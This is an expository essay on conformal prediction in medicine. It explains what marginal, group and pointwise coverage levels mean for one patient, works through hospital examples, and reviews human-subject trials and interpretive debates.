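# What a Marginal or Group Coverage Level Means for One Individual's Prediction

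## What a coverage level promises and to whom

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns the output of any predictive model into a prediction set, a list or range of answers meant to contain the true one. For a photograph of a skin lesion, the set might be "melanoma or benign mole". For a patient starting a blood-pressure drug, it might be "a fall of 10 to 15 mmHg". The user chooses a coverage level, say 90 percent, and the method sizes the sets so that at least that share of them contain the true answer. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed the method in the 1990s. Statisticians and machine learning researchers have widely adopted it in the last decade, largely because the guarantee holds for any model, however inaccurate.

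The guarantee applies to a population of cases. A person who receives a prediction set is a single case and belongs to many smaller populations, such as men, people over 60, smokers, and patients of one hospital. The coverage rate, the share of sets that contain the true answer, can differ between these groups. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference class problem, and they were debating it long before machine learning.

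A patient can be told correctly that a method's prediction sets are right 90 percent of the time and still not know how often they are right for people like him. How much he learns from this depends on exactly what the method guarantees.

### Building a prediction set

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction. It needs a trained model and a separate batch of n cases with known answers that played no part in the training. That batch is the calibration set. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a recipe of four steps:

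1. Pick a score that measures how badly an answer fits a case. When the model outputs a probability for each possible diagnosis, a common score is one minus the probability of the diagnosis in question. A diagnosis at 95 percent scores 0.05, and one at 2 percent scores 0.98.
2. Compute the score of the true answer for each of the n calibration cases, and sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
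3. Take the score in position ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where α is the error rate the user will accept (0.1 for a 90 percent level) and the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold.
4. For a new case, score every possible answer, and put into the prediction set each answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose there are 99 calibration patients and the level is 90 percent. The position is 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new patient will contain every diagnosis to which the model gives at least 15 percent. A patient with five candidate diagnoses at 55, 25, 12, 5 and 3 percent gets a set of two. A patient with one diagnosis at 93 percent gets a singleton set, which contains one answer. With very few calibration cases, the position can be larger than the number of scores (with eight cases, 0.9 × 9 rounds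 up to 9), and then the set contains every possible answer.

None of this requires an accurate model. A poor model gives low probabilities to the true answers, so the threshold is high and the sets are large. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores are pure noise, each set is a random sample of the possible answers, just large enough to reach the coverage level.

### Why the guarantee holds

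*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) goes through several proofs. The simplest uses ranks. Adding the new patient, with his true but still unknown diagnosis, to the 99 calibration patients gives 100 scores. If no two scores are equal and the 100 cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability, then the new patient's score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks.

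His set contains his true diagnosis exactly when the score of that diagnosis is no higher than the threshold, which is the 90th smallest of the other 99 scores. That happens exactly when his score is among the 90 smallest of all 100. The chance of this is 90 in 100. For other values of n and α the same counting gives a coverage of

⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ / (n + 1),

which is never below 1 − α and never more than 1/(n + 1) above it. Ties between scores can only raise it.

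Exchangeability is the one substantial assumption. Independent draws from a single population satisfy it, as does drawing names from a hat without putting them back. It fails when the new patient comes from a different population. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, trained tumor classifiers on tissue images from three medical centers and tested them on images from two others. Coverage fell below the chosen level at the new centers, and recalibrating on 1,000 images from those centers restored it. Coverage also fell short when they kept the original centers but changed the mix of tumor and healthy images.

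The rank argument uses only the fact that the new patient is one of 100 shuffled cases. His age and sex may affect which answers end up in his set, but they play no part in calculating the 90 percent. If a doctor notices that he is a man over 60, and knows that men over 60 tend to have high scores, she no longer has a reason to treat the 100 ranks as equally likely for him. The theorem still holds, but its probability applies to a patient about whom we know only that he is one of the shuffled cases.

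### What the 90 percent is an average of

Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) remark in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* that the probability in the guarantee is "over everything that is random". For split conformal prediction with a model already trained, that means the calibration set, the new case and its outcome.

The calibration set matters because a hospital normally calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for every patient, whereas the guarantee is an average over the many calibration sets it might have drawn. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, measured how much coverage varies between calibration sets, using a model that sorted images of colon tissue into nine types. They calibrated repeatedly at a 90 percent level, drawing a new small calibration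 set each time. Average coverage was above 90 percent, as the theorem requires. But with only ten calibration cases, 19 percent of the sets produced coverage below 85 percent, and a hospital that had drawn one of those sets would have kept that lower coverage until it recalibrated.

That result is almost exactly what the theory predicts. With ten calibration cases, the threshold is the largest of the ten scores, so the coverage rate drops below 85 percent whenever all ten fall in the lowest 85 percent of the population's scores. For independent cases, the chance of that is 0.85 to the tenth power, or about 20 percent. The problem shrinks as the calibration set grows. Kladny and colleagues saw no rates below 85 percent with 200 cases, and Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that 1,000 cases typically give a rate between 88 and 92 percent. A hospital that wants more assurance can also calibrate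 at a slightly stricter level than the one it announces. Kladny and colleagues' objection is therefore serious for rare diseases and small clinics, but elsewhere it is mostly a reason to collect more data.

Adding calibration data does not change the fact that coverage is an average over new cases. As the calibration set grows, the threshold approaches the 90th percentile of scores in the whole population. If most of a group's scores lie above that percentile, the prediction sets will miss the true answer for most of that group, however large the calibration set is. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90 percent of people belong to group A and 10 percent to group B. The sets always contain the true answer for group A and never for group B, so overall coverage is still 90 percent.

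The average over outcomes is the hardest one to remove. Two patients with identical records can differ in whether they have the disease. So even a coverage rate for patients with exactly this man's recorded features would be an average over their different outcomes.

### Marginal, group and pointwise coverage

These averages can be taken over narrower groups of cases, and statisticians have names for the stages. X stands for the features recorded for the new case, Y for its true answer, and C(X) for its prediction set. A vertical bar means "given that".

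Marginal coverage is what split conformal prediction guarantees. It averages over all new cases in the population:

P( Y ∈ C(X) ) ≥ 1 − α

Group coverage averages only over the members of one named group G, such as women or people over 60:

P( Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ G ) ≥ 1 − α

Pointwise coverage averages only over cases with exactly the same recorded features x, and requires the inequality for every x:

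P( Y ∈ C(X) | X = x ) ≥ 1 − α for every x

All three still average over the calibration set and over the outcome.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference between marginal and pointwise coverage with a doctor who gives each patient a 95 percent range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. Under marginal coverage, the ranges are right for 95 percent of the patients who might come in. They could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients to keep the overall rate at 95 percent. Pointwise coverage would rule this out, because each range would need a 95 percent chance of being right for a patient with that age, family history and symptoms.

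Marginal coverage is the average of the group coverage rates, weighted by group size. Mehrtens and colleagues give an invented dermatology example in which 95 percent of patients are white, with a coverage rate of 92 percent, and 5 percent are black, with a rate of 62 percent. The weighted average is 90.5 percent, so a hospital that looked only at the total would see nothing wrong. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) reports the same pattern in forecasts of Alzheimer's disease, where surplus coverage among patients who are easy to predict cancels the shortfall among those who are hard to predict.

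The smaller a group is, the lower its coverage rate can fall. At a 90 percent level there are at most 10 misses per 100 patients, and in the worst case all of them are in one group. That group's coverage rate can be as low as 80 percent if it makes up half the population, 50 percent if it makes up a fifth, and zero if it makes up a tenth. In general, the lowest possible rate for a group with share p of the population is 1 − α/p, or zero if that number is negative, where α is the allowed miss rate.

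One crude remedy is to raise the overall level until coverage is tolerable even for the worst-covered group. Barber and colleagues calculate that securing 95 percent coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population would require an overall level of 99.5 percent, and the resulting ranges would usually be extremely wide. They also prove that no method can do essentially better if it has to work for every such group, however it is defined, and for every distribution of the data.

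Group coverage is much easier to achieve for a few non-overlapping groups fixed in advance. The hospital calibrates separately within each group, setting the threshold for women from women's scores and the threshold for men from men's. The rank argument then applies within each group as it did for the whole, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that group coverage follows. But at a 90 percent level, a group needs at least nine calibration cases before its sets can exclude any answer, and far more before its coverage rate is steady. Mehrtens and colleagues note that the method requires separate calibration data for each combination of attributes, which is hard to find for rare conditions. In the Alzheimer's work, separate calibration brought most of the high-risk groups up to the intended level, but not the very rarest, which had fewer than 20 calibration cases, or some extremely rare combinations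 with occasional very large errors.

Groups need not be demographic, either. For a patient, one obvious group is the people who received a set like his own. Mehrtens and colleagues consider a test with two possible answers and a 90 percent coverage level. In the first case, the method gives 80 percent of patients a single correct answer, 10 percent a single wrong answer, and 10 percent both answers. In the second, it gives 90 percent of patients both answers and 10 percent a single wrong answer. Marginal coverage is 90 percent in both cases, but among patients who receive a single answer, it is right for eight in nine in the first case and for none in the second.

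Pointwise coverage would resolve these concerns, but no useful method can guarantee it for every distribution of the data. When feature values never repeat exactly, any method with this guarantee must return numerical ranges of infinite average length, a result that Barber and colleagues restate from earlier work. For a finite list of answers, Tibshirani and colleagues prove that the sets must contain on average at least a 1 − α share of the list. This is no better than returning the whole list with probability 1 − α and an empty set otherwise.

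*Posterior Conformal Prediction* (Zhang and Candès, 2026) gives the example of a model that forecasts election results by county. Marginal coverage concerns a county picked at random, whereas pointwise coverage would concern Santa Clara County itself, once the recorded features are detailed enough to single it out. There is only one Santa Clara County, and the votes in other counties are no evidence about the vote there unless one assumes something about how counties resemble each other.

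Exact pointwise coverage is possible under added assumptions. Tibshirani and colleagues show that the textbook prediction range from linear regression has it, provided that outcomes follow a linear formula plus normally distributed noise of constant spread. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) describes the general choice as either adding structure of this sort or accepting a statement that holds only in the limit of ever larger samples. The impossibility result means that nobody can certify from the data alone that a particular patient's pointwise coverage is at least 90 percent. His coverage may well be that high, so the result does not imply that the sets are unreliable for him.

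### One thousand patients

An invented hospital makes prediction sets for 1,000 patients at a 90 percent level and later learns every true answer. It then publishes how often the sets were right, by sex and by age:

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | ? of 350 | ? of 350 | 654 of 700 (93 percent) |
| Over 60 | ? of 150 | ? of 150 | 246 of 300 (82 percent) |
| Total | 470 of 500 (94 percent) | 430 of 500 (86 percent) | 900 of 1,000 (90 percent) |

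The patient is a man over 60. The published coverage figures that apply to him are 90 percent for all the hospital's patients, 86 percent for men, and 82 percent for people over 60. These figures do not support the conclusion that his own rate is around 82 to 86 percent.

Let w be the number of women over 60 whose sets contained the true answer. The sets were right for 246 patients over 60, so they were right for 246 − w of the men over 60. They were right for 470 women, so they were right for 470 − w of the women under 60. There are only 350 women under 60, which means that w is at least 120. There are only 150 women over 60, so w is at most 150. (The men under 60 number 350 as well, and they add no further restriction.) Every whole number from 120 to 150 fits the published totals. Here are the two ends of that range:

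| | If w = 150 | If w = 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Women under 60 | 320 of 350 (91 percent) | 350 of 350 (100 percent) |
| Women over 60 | 150 of 150 (100 percent) | 120 of 150 (80 percent) |
| Men under 60 | 334 of 350 (95 percent) | 304 of 350 (87 percent) |
| Men over 60 | 96 of 150 (64 percent) | 126 of 150 (84 percent) |

So the rate for women over 60 can be anywhere from 80 to 100 percent, and the rate for men over 60 anywhere from 64 to 84 percent. If the rate for older men is 64 percent, the sets miss more than a third of them while covering more than 90 percent of every other group. If it is 84 percent, the sets cover older men about as often as they cover younger men and older women. The hospital's report would be the same in both cases.

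Raising every published figure to the promised level would help, but coverage could still fall short where the groups overlap. Suppose the sets were right for exactly 90 percent of women, of men, of people under 60 and of people over 60. The same subtraction shows that the rate for men over 60 could still be as low as 80 percent.

The hospital has the records and could count the men over 60. Suppose it finds that the sets covered 96 of 150, or 64 percent. That is a better figure for this patient than 86 or 82 percent in that it comes from people more like him, but it is also less precise. With 150 people, chance alone could easily move the rate by seven or eight points in either direction. The same problem also recurs within this group. Suppose this patient has diabetes, as do 30 of the 150. All 30 could be among the 54 men whose sets missed, or none could, so the count of 96 is consistent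 with any coverage rate from zero to 100 percent for older men with diabetes.

The hospital can count again in a narrower group, then narrow it further by smoking, kidney function and family history. Twenty yes-or-no features make more than a million combinations, and the hospital has only a thousand patients. Well before the list of features is complete, the group contains only one patient, and its coverage rate is either zero or 100 percent. Nobody knows which until that patient's true answer is known.

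The doctor now has four coverage figures: 90 percent for all the hospital's patients, 86 percent for men, 82 percent for patients over 60, and 64 percent for men over 60. There is no usable figure for any group that resembles this patient more closely. All four figures are correct, but statisticians and philosophers disagree about which of them, if any, applies to him.

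## The view that a prediction set states one patient's own uncertainty

The simplest reading of a 90 percent prediction set is that it has a 90 percent chance of containing this particular patient's diagnosis. On this view, the doctor can ignore coverage figures for groups such as men or people over 60, because the method has already taken the patient's age, sex and symptoms into account. Researchers often describe prediction sets this way. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) says that a set {B, D} at the 95 percent level means "the disease is either B or D with 95% probability". *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* (2025), a study of skin lesions, correctly states that the guarantee is marginal, but adds that each individual also gets an uncertainty bound. A paper on multiple sclerosis makes the claim in its title, *Conformal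 prediction enables disease course prediction and allows individualized diagnostic uncertainty* (2025).

### "Are you sure?"

The fullest case for this view is a commentary in *Nature Medicine* by Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues (2023), *Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient*. Developers usually judge a medical AI model by its accuracy across a test population. Banerji and colleagues argue that patients differ too much for that figure to help any one of them. Women having a heart attack have different symptoms from men, and a drug that saves some patients causes serious side effects in others. If a patient asks "Are you sure?", a doctor relying on the model's overall accuracy can only give the same answer whether the case is easy or hard.

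Banerji and colleagues give the example of a patient with a headache. A conventional model might give migraine a probability of 95 percent. That number reflects only how the patient's data compare with the model's training data, and a badly trained model can give the same probability to a wrong diagnosis. Conformal prediction checks such numbers against patients whose diagnoses are known, and returns a shortlist of diagnoses instead of a single one. The doctor has reason to be confident if the list is short, but needs more information, perhaps from a scan, if it is long. Banerji and colleagues also suggest adjusting the method so that the list includes dangerous conditions even when they are unlikely.

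So far this is a good argument for lists of varying length. But the commentary then describes conformal prediction as giving "a rigorous assessment of uncertainty for each individual", with a shortlist guaranteed to contain the patient's true diagnosis at whatever level the clinician picks. Chakraborti, Banerji and colleagues (2025) are more careful in *Personalized uncertainty quantification in artificial intelligence*. They want rigorous personalised assessments in defence and banking as well as medicine, but they write that the statistical frameworks needed are "currently incomplete".

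The complaint about average accuracy is sound, but it applies equally to the coverage level. A patient with an obvious migraine and a patient with a baffling headache get different lists of possible diagnoses but the same 90 percent coverage level.

### What the patient's data determine

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, cites the commentary as a misreading in her blog post *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*. Replying to a reader there, she distinguishes two things that people confuse. Conformal prediction uses each patient's own data to produce his prediction set, but that does not mean its guarantee holds conditional on those data. Such a guarantee is called pointwise coverage, and no useful method can provide it without further assumptions.

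If a tailor cuts every suit to measure and 90 percent of them fit, the 90 percent describes his customers as a group, even though he made each suit for one person. A customer with sloping shoulders might have good reason to expect a lower chance of a good fit.

The headache example shows where the two differ. With the threshold of 0.85 from the earlier calculation, a list contains every diagnosis to which the model gives at least 15 percent. One patient has a migraine, and the model gives migraine 95 percent. Another has bleeding in the brain, but his symptoms look so much like a migraine that the model also gives migraine 95 percent, and bleeding only 1 percent. Both patients get a list containing only migraine, and both hear that the method is right 90 percent of the time.

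Banerji and colleagues write that the list will be long if the model is overconfident. That is true if the model is overconfident in general, because calibration then sets a higher threshold for everyone. If the threshold went up to 0.97, each list would include every diagnosis the model gives at least 3 percent. The patient with the bleed would still get a list without it. Calibration corrects the model's overconfidence by the same amount for every patient and can't single out those for whom the model is badly wrong. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) reports that misses are concentrated in cases like this, where the classifier is confident and wrong.

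The commentary's guarantee holds for a patient about whom nobody knows anything yet. It is a mistake to keep applying the 90 percent after learning who he is and what his list contains. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares this mistake to a familiar error about 95 percent confidence intervals, which is to think that an interval already computed has a 95 percent chance of containing the true value.

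Hullman's blog post lists four misreadings that she has met in medical papers:

1. Conformal prediction provides individualised uncertainty. This is the error she finds in the commentary.
2. The score makes the method robust when new patients differ from the old ones. Some papers describe the score as a measure of how strange a patient is, as if it could detect such a change. In fact it measures how badly a candidate answer fits a patient according to the model.
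3. Newer variants keep their coverage when the population changes, with no added assumptions. Even the least demanding variant she knows of requires the user to choose in advance which kinds of change to guard against.
4. Conformal prediction can only ever provide marginal coverage. This is a mistake made by sceptics, who overlook the methods that provide coverage for each named group or each diagnosis.

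The last item matters for judging Banerji and colleagues, because group coverage would take a hospital part of the way to what they want.

Even pointwise coverage might not be the number the doctor wants, because it is conditional only on the features in the record, and she often knows more than that. She may have noticed that the patient's neck is stiff or that he seems confused. Hullman and colleagues argue that whenever the expert has information the model lacks, she should expect probabilities based on the model's information alone to be wrong from her point of view. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants the software to report the patient's own uncertainty, since hospitals keep doctors in charge partly because they expect doctors to notice such things.

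The personalised view is right only about the size of the set, which varies between patients and carries information about the case. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* (2026), a lung cancer study, sensibly interprets a set containing both "will respond" and "will not respond" to mean that the biomarkers measured so far are not enough to predict the response, so the patient needs closer monitoring or further tests. On this reading, the set is no reason to expect the treatment to fail.

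However, that information depends on the model, so a long list can reflect a weak model as easily as a hard case. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* (2026) compared prediction sets for images of cervical cells with the labels that several experts had given each image. The sets reliably contained the true class, but they often also contained classes that were unlikely given the experts' labels.

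### When the set contains one answer

Reading a prediction set as one patient's own uncertainty does the most damage when the set contains a single label, because people are most ready to act on such sets. *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* (2026) proposes retesting people whose set contains both possible labels and states that singleton sets "support more decisive triage". *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (2026) describes the model as sometimes giving "one (correct) answer" and sometimes several.

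Suppose a hospital produces 1,000 prediction sets at a 90 percent level and later learns every true diagnosis:

| | Sets | Contained the truth | Coverage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 600 | 510 | 85 percent |
| Several answers | 400 | 390 | 97.5 percent |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 90 percent |

The hospital's prediction sets achieve exactly the coverage it promised. But a patient whose set contains only "migraine" belongs to a group whose sets include the correct diagnosis 85 percent of the time. Of the 100 misses, 90 are among patients whose doctors saw a single diagnosis and so had the least reason to look further.

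Short sets can still mark the easier cases, as Banerji and colleagues expect. Suppose the model's leading diagnosis is correct for 200 of the 400 patients with several answers, or 50 percent, compared with 85 percent of those with a singleton. The longer lists still contain the true diagnosis more often than the singletons do, because they can include it even when the leading diagnosis is wrong. A doctor who wants to know how far to trust the leading diagnosis should therefore look at the length of the list, and she will be misled if she takes the 90 percent as the chance that this diagnosis is correct.

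The rate for these lone answers could have been as low as 83 percent by the earlier formula for the worst-covered group, and lower if they had been rarer.

Coverage can be nearly the same for prediction sets of different sizes. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, a study from Hullman's laboratory, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) calibrated an image classifier at a 95 percent level and measured coverage by set size on another 25,000 images. Sets with at most one label contained the truth 96 percent of the time, sets of two to 15 labels 95 percent, and larger sets 97 or 98 percent. Applying the 95 percent figure to a single-label set from that classifier would therefore have been about right. The theorem does not guarantee this, so a hospital has to measure coverage by set size for its own classifier before making the same claim.

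If it finds 85 percent, it should print 85 percent beside sets that contain a single answer. That is clearly better than printing 90 percent, but it is still a group's rate and can hide differences within the group, as the rate for older men could.

A user's belief in a lone answer also depends on how she interprets the coverage level. Hullman and colleagues describe several strategies that people might follow, three of which lead to different probabilities for "migraine". A user who knows how often lone answers are correct will give it 85 percent. One who takes the level at face value will give it 90 percent. One who treats the set as a complete list of the possibilities will give it 100 percent.

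Taking the coverage level at face value raises a further problem when the prediction set contains several answers. The set doesn't indicate which of them are more likely, so the user has to judge that herself. In an example from Hullman and colleagues, someone first gives three possible answers probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, then receives a 95 percent set containing only the last two. She assigns 95 percent to the set and divides it between the two answers in their original ratio of two to one, which gives them about 63 percent and 32 percent and leaves 5 percent for the excluded answer. Hullman and colleagues classify this as reasoning from false beliefs about how the method produces sets.

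*Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) discusses a patient with chest discomfort whose doctor requests a scan to rule out serious causes, and whose insurer uses an automated rule to decide whether to pay. The paper recommends that the insurer compute the patient's risk from the probabilities of all the diagnoses. A partial list is enough if it comes with the total probability of the omitted diagnoses, because the insurer can then work out how large the risk might be. For a conformal set, that total is the probability that this patient's set omits the true diagnosis, which the coverage level does not provide.

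### What people do with prediction sets

Prediction sets could be useful to people even if their coverage level is wrong for the individual, and several experiments have measured whether they are useful.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with preregistered main comparisons. The researchers recruited 450 people online for three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for about a fifth of a second, choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment, and classifying a name in a sentence from Wikipedia. For each task, 50 people worked unaided, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers every time, and 50 saw conformal sets of varying size. The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of set, so the sets differed only in how many answers they contained and how much that number varied.

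People with conformal sets were more accurate than people with fixed lists of three on all three tasks (p = 0.01, 0.02 and 0.0008). On the emotion task, they scored 59 percent, compared with 55 percent for people with fixed lists. The advantage over unaided people was larger. Conformal sets did not consistently make people faster, and on two of the three tasks the model's top answer alone was more accurate than the people it assisted. The gains were greatest when the set contained one answer.

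This is good evidence for the personalised view's claim about set size. Coverage was the same in both assisted groups, so it can't explain the difference. The conformal sets were smaller on average, and their size reflected how hard the case was for the model. People working unaided also did worse on cases with larger sets, so set size was related to difficulty for humans too.

Participants chose an answer from the conformal set in 95, 92 and 99 percent of trials, against stated levels of 94, 92 and 98 percent. They could have matched these levels this closely without understanding them. They saw the correct answer after every trial, so they could learn from experience how far to trust the sets. And anyone who recognised the object would choose an answer outside the set whenever the set left out the correct one, however they interpreted the percentage.

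Zhang and colleagues found more mixed results in a harder task. They recruited 600 people to label 16 images each, choosing from 1,000 labels. A quarter of the participants had no help. The others saw the model's top answer with its probability, its top ten answers with probabilities, or a conformal set at a 95 percent level. Twelve of the 16 images had heavy blur, snow, frost or similar damage, of a kind absent from the calibration set.

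Overall accuracy was 41 percent without help and 63, 64 and 66 percent with the three displays, with conformal sets slightly ahead. On the easy damaged images, conformal sets were the worst of the three, with 80 percent accuracy compared to 90 percent for the single top answer. They did best on the hard damaged images with relatively small sets, where people scored 45 percent with conformal sets, 36 percent with ten answers and 17 percent with one. The single answer made people less accurate on those images, since they scored 24 percent without any help.

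On the hard undamaged images, people with conformal sets were 74 percent accurate when the sets averaged eight labels and 53 percent accurate when they averaged about 51. Coverage was 90 percent in both groups of images. The harder images may account for some of the drop, but long lists were plainly difficult to use. When people with conformal sets mislabelled an undamaged image, their set included the correct label 60 percent of the time.

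Hullman and her colleagues could not observe what people do when the stated coverage level is false, because the conformal sets' coverage held up well on the damaged images they used. Hullman acknowledges this important gap in another blog post. She is more sympathetic to the method than critics such as the computer scientist Ben Recht, and suggests that even a set with a misleading guarantee may help if it makes someone consider more possibilities. That seems plausible for long sets, but a wrong singleton offers no other possibilities to consider.

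A later trial tested whether prediction sets help with all groups of cases equally. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, recruited another 600 people for three new tasks, again with 50 people in each condition. They compared ordinary conformal sets with sets calibrated separately for each group, both at a 90 percent level. For each group of cases they calculated how much the sets raised the odds of a correct answer, compared with people working unaided. The table shows the ratio between the group that benefited most and the group that benefited least, so that 1 means equal benefit:

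| Task and groups | Ordinary calibration | Separate calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation from a photograph, by age | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Occupation from a biography, by gender | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Emotion from a voice recording, by gender | 1.01 | 1.28 |

In the photograph task, separate calibration cut the largest gap in coverage between age groups from 11.4 percentage points to 2.6. But some groups were harder for the model, and reaching 90 percent coverage for them required larger sets. The largest gap in average set size therefore grew from 0.75 answers to 3.16. With these sets, the odds of a correct answer were 37 percent higher than without help for photographs of younger people and 9 percent lower for photographs of older people, although the decrease could be due to chance.

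This result is surprising for anyone who sees a group's coverage rate as the thing to fix. For an older patient, it means the hospital could raise coverage for people like him to the promised level without making his doctor any better at diagnosing him. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues recommend aiming for equal set sizes instead of equal coverage, but the sets will then miss the truth more often for the harder groups. That trade may be worth making when people struggle with long lists, though it is much less attractive when the danger is that nobody thinks of the right diagnosis.

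### Trials with doctors

The participants in these three experiments were members of the public doing everyday tasks. Doctors might handle a list of eight diagnoses better, since they already reason with lists of candidates. Hullman and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians said they could use prediction sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous and to rule in conditions that mean a patient should stay in hospital.

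*On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025) tested a related idea by asking 259 clinicians to diagnose and treat hospitalised patients. Their accuracy was 66 percent without AI and 56 percent when they saw inaccurate AI predictions, and it recovered when the system withheld doubtful predictions and told them so. The samples leave wide margins of error around both percentages. Still, the result supports telling doctors when the model is unreliable, which is what Banerji and colleagues most want. The study did not test prediction sets, because the clinicians saw either one prediction or none.

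*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment that collected 2,020 assessments from radiologists. According to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, an account of the study for health managers, one group saw a single diagnosis from GPT-4, another saw five diagnoses in order of likelihood, and a third saw step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. The group that saw the reasoning was the most accurate. Every patient's list had five diagnoses and no coverage level, so the experiment can't show whether a list that gets longer for harder cases would have done better.

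Other work on medical decisions did not involve doctors. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) used synthetic patient records for diagnosis, and its "human" prediction sets came from a rule that picked the most likely diagnoses from a list. It reports that combining these sets with AI prediction sets improved on the "human" sets alone.

None of these trials asked participants what they took a coverage level to mean. In the emotion task of Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, the screen read "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of", followed by the set. Participants therefore saw the 92% presented as a fact about the comment in front of them, and the trial measured only how well they chose. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether people misread coverage levels in the way they misread confidence intervals. They probably do, since Hullman and colleagues cite earlier studies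 in which even researchers, who use confidence intervals in their work, had trouble interpreting them correctly.

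## The view that the level describes only the procedure

Statisticians often correct people who misread confidence intervals, and many apply the same correction to prediction sets. They say that a 90 percent coverage level describes how often the method succeeds over many uses. In their view, one patient's set either contains the correct diagnosis or doesn't, and 90 percent is not the probability that it does.

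### From confidence intervals to prediction sets

The correction goes back to the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in 1937. A confidence interval is a range calculated from data to capture an unknown constant, such as a drug's average effect. Before the data arrive, the ends of the range are random, and a 95 percent method has a 95 percent chance of producing a range that contains the constant. Afterwards nothing is random. If the range runs from 1 to 2, the constant either lies between 1 and 2 or it doesn't, so the probability that it does is either one or zero. According to *Confidence as Forecast* (Scott Lee, 2026), Neyman therefore advised the statistician to refuse to give any probability in between and simply state that the interval contains the constant. A statistician who does this throughout her career will be wrong about 5 percent of the time, even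 if every statement concerns a different problem.

Shafer and Vovk (2008), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, take the same position on prediction sets, although Vovk is one of the method's inventors. They explain it in terms of bets. Giving an event a 95 percent probability means offering odds of 19 to 1 on it and accepting either side of the bet. That offer is safe for a 95 percent prediction set before anyone has seen any cases. But whoever made the offer may want to withdraw it once they know the past cases, the new patient's features and the set itself.

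In 2024, Ben Recht, the critic of conformal prediction mentioned earlier, complained that its guarantees blur this distinction by "conflating the probability the algorithm is correct with the probability the prediction is correct". Hullman quotes this charge in a comment below *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?*, where she discusses his posts. He also objects that researchers care too much about having a guarantee and too little about the width of the resulting ranges, since a method can promise 95 percent coverage from only two data points. To do so, the method must put every possible answer into every set.

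Many of the people who promote the method do make the mistake Recht describes, as the medical papers in the previous section show, but the mistake is not part of the theorem. Hullman accepts most of his points but notes that people have long made the same complaint about confidence intervals. In her view, no method captures all of our uncertainty, so the value of a prediction set depends on how people use it and what they would otherwise have used.

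Neyman's argument also fits a patient's diagnosis better than the fall in his blood pressure next month. The diagnosis is already a fact when the doctor sees the prediction set, much like Neyman's unknown constant, but the fall in blood pressure may not be. Shafer and Vovk write that for outcomes not yet settled, there is in theory a probability that this particular range will turn out right, but it depends on quantities that nobody knows.

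In one of their examples, students of the mathematician Emanuel Czuber drew balls in 1900 from an urn that held six numbered balls, and counted how often ball number 1 came up in every 100 draws. From the first 19 counts, a textbook formula gives a 95 percent prediction that the next count will be between 10 and 23, and it was 16. Anyone who knows what is in the urn can calculate the true chance of a count in that range, which is about 94 percent. If the first 19 counts had been closer together, the range would have been narrower and the true chance lower, but the stated level would still have been 95 percent. Someone who doesn't know what is in the urn can't tell how the true chance differs from the stated level. So when the outcome is still open, Neyman's point that nothing random remains does not apply, and the case for withholding a probability rests on ignorance of the true chance.

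### Sets that give themselves away

A diagnostic program could ignore the patient and pick a whole number from 1 to 10 at random. On a 10 it would return an empty list, and on any other number it would return every diagnosis in the textbook. The full list always contains the true diagnosis and the empty list never does, so the program's coverage is exactly 90 percent. That level is valid, but it is worthless as a description of any list the program produces, because a doctor who sees the list already knows whether it contains the true diagnosis.

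This program even has pointwise coverage: it is right for 90 percent of the patients who fit any given description, such as diabetic men of 63 with a stiff neck, because the random number has nothing to do with the patient. Recht and many doctors would like to have this guarantee, but although it holds exactly here, the 90 percent is wrong for every single list. Even someone who knew everything about the patient would still need to look at the output to know the chance that a particular list is right.

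Real conformal methods can also produce sets that are certain to be right or certain to be wrong, though usually less often. Shafer and Vovk describe a problem with two possible labels, in which a 95 percent set can contain one label, both or neither. A set with both labels must include the correct one, and an empty set can't. Both kinds of set can occur while the method as a whole is right 95 percent of the time.

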